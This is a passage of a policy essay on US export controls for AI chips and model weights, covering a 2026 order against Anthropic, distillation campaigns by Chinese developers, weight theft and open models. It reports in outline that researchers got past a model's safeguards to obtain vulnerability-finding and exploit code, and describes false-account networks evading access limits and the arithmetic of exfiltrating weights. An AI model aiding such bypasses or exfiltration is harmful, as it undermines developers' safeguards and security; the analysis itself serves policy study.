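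The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would go further by letting BIS control remote access directly instead of through the movement of chips. That could close the gap in the last row of the table above, since Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. It could also cover resellers that own no hardware. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests. A control on access itself would have to distinguish a laboratory training a large model from the many foreign customers who briefly rent a few chips, and the operator would still have to know which kind of customer it was serving.

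## What the cases imply for frontier model weights

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad still has to train its own model, but it can save much of that work by using a finished American one. It usually does this by sending questions over the internet to a model on the developer's servers. It could instead get a copy of the weights and run the model on its own chips.

Developers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. American export law has covered closed weights in a rule that BIS never enforced, and access to models over the internet in an order that lasted 18 days.

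### Weights under the export rules

BIS first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The new classification, 4E091, was part of a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. According to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, the classification covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. If an H100 runs at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers, reaching that threshold takes about 70 million hours of chip time, or about a month on 100,000 chips. DeepSeek reported using about a twenty-fifth as much chip time to train its V3 model.

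The classification did not cover published weights or any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have exempted some closed models.

Sending covered weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries and territories. These companies could keep weights in most other countries if the storage site met BIS's security guidelines. Applications from companies based elsewhere would face a presumption of denial. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over closed models that foreign companies trained on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn thought this would include almost all foreign companies' closed models, but doubted that every foreign developer would hear of the claim or submit to it.

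The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) partly with front companies in mind. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS considered evasion through foreign subsidiaries an even greater risk for weights than for chips, because a copy of the weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. The rule applied the same ultimate-parent test to weights that BIS already used for chips, with the same weakness against front companies. It also added a red flag for cloud companies. A provider that helped a customer from outside the allied group train a covered model was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

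The licence requirement was due to start on 15 May 2025. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave companies another eight months to meet the storage guidelines. BIS told its enforcement staff in May 2025 to ignore the whole scheme, so neither date mattered. Morrison Foerster notes that the classification stayed in the regulations, unused, until BIS removed it in its November 2026 rule on rented computing power.

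No classification now covers weights specifically, but closed weights from an American developer generally remain subject to the regulations, so sending them to most companies on the Entity List still requires a licence. Sending them to an unlisted Chinese company would usually require one only if the developer knew of a forbidden end use or BIS told it to apply. This gap has had little practical effect so far, because developers of closed models have strong commercial reasons not to hand over their weights.

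### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

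According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the flaw minor. It later tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities.

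Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but normally to restrict dealings with particular companies. An order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

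The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. The letter did not identify the military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

It is even less clear that using a hosted model is an export. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But somebody who uses Fable receives answers and never sees the weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

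The government's best reply is probably that a rival can train its own model on a large number of answers and so reproduce some of the original's abilities. The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from this kind of export. Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that some answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build, for example, an attack tool. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them.

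The weights classification, which was still formally in the regulations in June, would not have helped much. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on them mainly affects the developer's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Commerce eased the order on 26 June. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that let listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more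 innocent requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so a court is less likely to decide whether access to a model is an export. BIS's November rule on rented computing power did not treat remote use of chips as an export, which somewhat weakens the June theory that access to a model is one.

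### How barred users reach closed models

Anthropic does not sell access to its models in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in China or other places it does not serve. This threshold resembles the one in BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule, and companies can get around it in the same ways.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using false accounts to access Claude. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a normal way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude.

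| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities it sought | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other answers | Account data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Account data and infrastructure; the timing fitted its product plans |

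The three companies used about 24,000 accounts, which averaged roughly 690 exchanges each. A busy programmer could reach that in a month or two, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the companies. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so its accounts must have been much busier than average.

The developers used commercial services that resell access to American models. One service ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Chip resellers work in a similar way, because the seller knows the account holder and only the reseller knows the customer. But a chip reseller has to receive, store and ship goods, while the service just opens another account when Anthropic closes one.

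Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users. Its announcement describes the kinds of evidence but does not include the records. WhatsApp made a similar choice in its contempt motion against NSO, and lost. Anthropic also has a commercial interest here, since it competes with the companies it accuses and wants stricter chip controls. Its claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models is much harder to assess than its count of exchanges. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are very few compared with the text used to train a large model, although well-chosen examples can contribute more than their share of that text.

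OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House committee that month, accusing DeepSeek employees of accessing its models through outside services that disguised where the requests came from.

Breaking a developer's terms of service does not necessarily break export law. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but even if it became law, using a model from abroad could become an export offence only after BIS controlled the model, and no classification currently does so.

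### Chips, spyware and weights compared

The earlier cases are useful for thinking about weights only where the goods are alike, and in some respects they differ a great deal.

| Question | AI chips | Spyware | A copy of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count it? | Yes, in principle; each chip is a physical object with a serial number | The vendor can count its customers and often the devices they monitor | No; a new copy leaves the original unchanged |
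| Does it wear out? | Slowly, through failures and newer chips | Quickly, because phone makers fix the bugs it uses | No, though newer models overtake it |
| Does it need the vendor? | Hardly; smuggled chips run without Nvidia's service | Yes, for new exploits and usually for support | No |
| Can the vendor recall it? | No; somebody has to seize it | Partly; an old copy may still infect phones that lack updates | No |
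| What does a copy cost? | Nobody can copy a chip; another one costs tens of thousands of dollars | Very little for the software, but a working exploit is expensive | The price of storage and an internet connection |

Developers of closed models do not usually publish their size, but some open models have about a trillion weights. If each weight takes up one byte, a copy is easy to move:

- 1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits
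- 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A terabyte of model weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a good office internet connection, at a billion bits a second, can send it in a little over two hours. By contrast, the people accused of diverting Supermicro's servers allegedly needed a logistics firm, unmarked boxes and a rented warehouse.

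The methods researchers use to estimate chip smuggling would be of little use for estimating theft of model weights. Customs offices do not record file transfers, and a thief can run a stolen model in an existing data centre. If the thief sold access to the model, its developer might recognise it from its answers, but a government that used it privately would leave outsiders very little evidence.

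Unlike someone with a copy of the model, a customer using a hosted model needs the developer for every answer, and the developer can count the answers and cut the customer off. Reddie distinguishes between access to a capability and possession of the technology. Most practical questions about controlling a model depend on which of these the customer has.

### Why certificates and inspections work badly for weights

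An end-use certificate for chips covers particular objects that an inspector can go and look for. If a company in Malaysia lawfully received a set of weights and an employee sent a copy to Shenzhen, the inspector would still find the weights intact on the right server in Malaysia. The employee would not have to leave a decoy, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did with dummy servers because the real ones had gone.

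Location checks have the same problem, because they rely on a secret key built into one chip, while model weights are a file that runs on any suitable machine. A developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can unlock them. Checking where those chips are would then be useful, but the encryption protects the weights only as long as nobody obtains an unencrypted copy.

Developers could also give each authorised host a slightly different version of the weights, as Hacking Team did with the spyware it supplied to customers. The differences could identify the host that lost the weights, but only after somebody found the stolen copy.

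Closed weights are easier to inspect in one respect, because so few organisations hold them. Anthropic, for example, sells its models through its own service and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. BIS has to watch for front companies among thousands of possible chip buyers, but it could name nearly all the legitimate holders of a closed model's weights. It would be sensible to inspect how well these holders protect the weights. The storage conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule were an early attempt at this, but BIS abandoned them before they applied to anyone.

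### What a developer can control by hosting the model

Hacking Team, and apparently NSO, could cut off a customer, but the software stayed on the customer's machines and might work for a while. A customer who loses access to a hosted model keeps no part of it. Anthropic showed this in June 2026, when it withdrew Fable and Mythos from every user within hours.

The developer withdrew its models from everybody because it could not tell which users were foreign. The order was therefore very effective at cutting off foreign users, but it cut off domestic users too. To exclude some customers and keep the rest, a developer needs to know who they are, and the accounts behind the distillation campaigns show that developers were far from knowing this.

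Checking passports would help establish a customer's nationality but would not expose front companies. A resident of Singapore can open an account with a real passport and pass the model's answers to a company in China. An account's behaviour is more revealing than its owner's passport. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in a coordinated pattern and shared payment methods. It also looks for very large numbers of similar questions about one narrow ability. In the Florida and Texas chip cases, too, money and volume were better clues than the names on the orders.

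A developer can watch for these patterns continuously, which is much better than having an official visit a warehouse once. Disconnecting an account, however, does not recover what its user has already learned. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, but by then MiniMax had collected many of the answers it wanted. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

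Hacking Team was reluctant to lose paying customers that misused its spyware. Developers of AI models have a similar reason to keep large customers. They also have a reason to stop competitors from copying their models, but that reason is much weaker when a customer wants to use the model for surveillance or cyberattacks and has no plans to build a rival.

### Theft and the five security levels

Rules on sales do nothing to stop the theft of model weights, because a thief needs neither a licence nor a front company. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, contains a widely used scale of security levels, each describing the attackers that a developer should be able to keep out.

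| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
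| 5 | The most capable states' highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024, RAND did not think developers could reach level 5 yet, and expected them to need help from national security agencies.

Developers' published targets have been lower. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and said that it did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. The measures included having a second person approve sensitive access and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends protection at RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Both documents describe what the companies intend, and outsiders have few ways to test whether the companies' defences would hold.

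Limits on outgoing data are promising because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. If the servers that run one copy of a model write 5,000 words a second for all their users, they send about 30 kilobytes a second. Capped at that rate, they would take more than a year to send a terabyte. An attacker who controlled 100 such groups of servers could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in four days. The developer would still have to notice the break-in, but would have four days to do so instead of two hours.

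Insiders are harder to stop because they have permission to be there. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to benefit China. The case shows that an employee could take valuable AI secrets out of one of the world's best-defended technology companies, although the files he stole were not model weights.

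RAND's scale may also make current defences look better than they are, because it measures attacks mostly by the people and money behind them. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If ten criminals with a model like that can do the work of 100 people, a developer that was safe from them in 2024 may not be safe now with the same security. The same models can help defenders find flaws first, and Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos for that purpose. Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends partly on who gets the better model, which is another reason the weights of these models are so sensitive.

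### How many chips a stolen model needs

Whoever steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. The model has to fit in the chips' memory, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough to hold a one-terabyte model but leaves very little memory for running it. Two eight-chip servers would leave more room. At a resale price of about $50,000 a chip, the 16 chips would cost about $800,000.

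Chip controls cannot realistically keep a government or a large company from getting 16 chips. Grunewald thinks about 40,000 H200s have lawfully entered mainland China, which would be enough for 2,500 16-chip installations.

Serving the public would take many more chips. If each installation produces 5,000 words a second and each user receives 25, it can serve 200 people at a time. A service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 installations, or 80,000 chips. Those chips would be a meaningful share of what China has and would not be available for training.

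Chip controls therefore limit how widely someone can use a stolen model, but give much less protection against uses that need few copies. A new chatbot business requires tens of thousands of chips, while an intelligence service searching for flaws in a few important programs may need only a few servers. Nearly all the protection against that kind of use has to come from keeping the weights secure.

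### Open models as a substitute

Many users do not need to steal or divert anything, because they can download a capable open-weight model. The best of these trail the best closed models by months. In its defense of Fable, Anthropic said it had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code that had led to the June order. Withdrawing Fable did not take that ability away from anyone who already had Kimi.

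The distillation campaigns suggest that the remaining gap between open-weight and closed models still matters, and that a lead of a few months is worth a lot to companies at the front of the field. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all publish open-weight models and knew as well as anyone how good such models were, but they still went to considerable trouble to use a closed one.

If a developer copies an ability from a closed model and then publishes its own weights, the ability becomes available to everyone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove the safeguards by training the model further. Front accounts can therefore do harm well beyond the company that opened them. Developers and officials who restrict access to a dangerous ability mostly gain time, perhaps a few months, to fix the software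 it could be used to attack.

BIS left published weights out of 4E091. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this put most open AI development beyond the controls and undermined their purpose. It is hard to see what else BIS could have done about weights that were already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at particular chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, though controls on them have the limits described above.

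The American government has considered going further. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called sanctions over Chinese open models "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Sanctions could discourage American companies from offering these models, but they would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

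A ban on publishing weights in the United States could also conflict with the Constitution. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government limited room to regulate open models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unsettled whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

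### Who decides on access, and who can study the models

Strict controls give a lot of power to whoever decides which users may have a model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the White House took this power in 2026 without a law from Congress. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a wide release in early July. The article warns that an administration could favour a company it likes, or give its own party's campaign staff a better model than the other side has.

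The events of June support this objection fairly well. Commerce acted through a private letter and published no standard that other developers could follow. The government was reportedly not planning similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and it was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but a fair process would have made that suspicion easier to answer. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that, as of October, the administration had still not published its framework for new models. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

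The objection applies less to securing the weights, because a developer can protect them from theft without letting officials choose its customers. Officials could also be given a limited power to stop a release. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, and wants mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. Only days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favouritism. These safeguards would not reduce the power of the few companies that hold the strongest models, and tighter security could even entrench it.

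Locking up every set of weights would make it harder to find out what the models might do, because some safety research needs the weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the weights were necessary for most of the studies it assessed that retrained models or examined their internal workings. Access over the internet was usually too limited for this work.

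A control like 4E091 would not have affected most of this work, because it did not cover published weights. It would mainly restrict research into the newest closed models, which outsiders can rarely examine in this way even without export controls. Developers could reduce the effect on that research by letting approved researchers retrain and inspect a model on the developer's own servers. They would have to vet those researchers properly, since Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes that people most often exploited to open false accounts.
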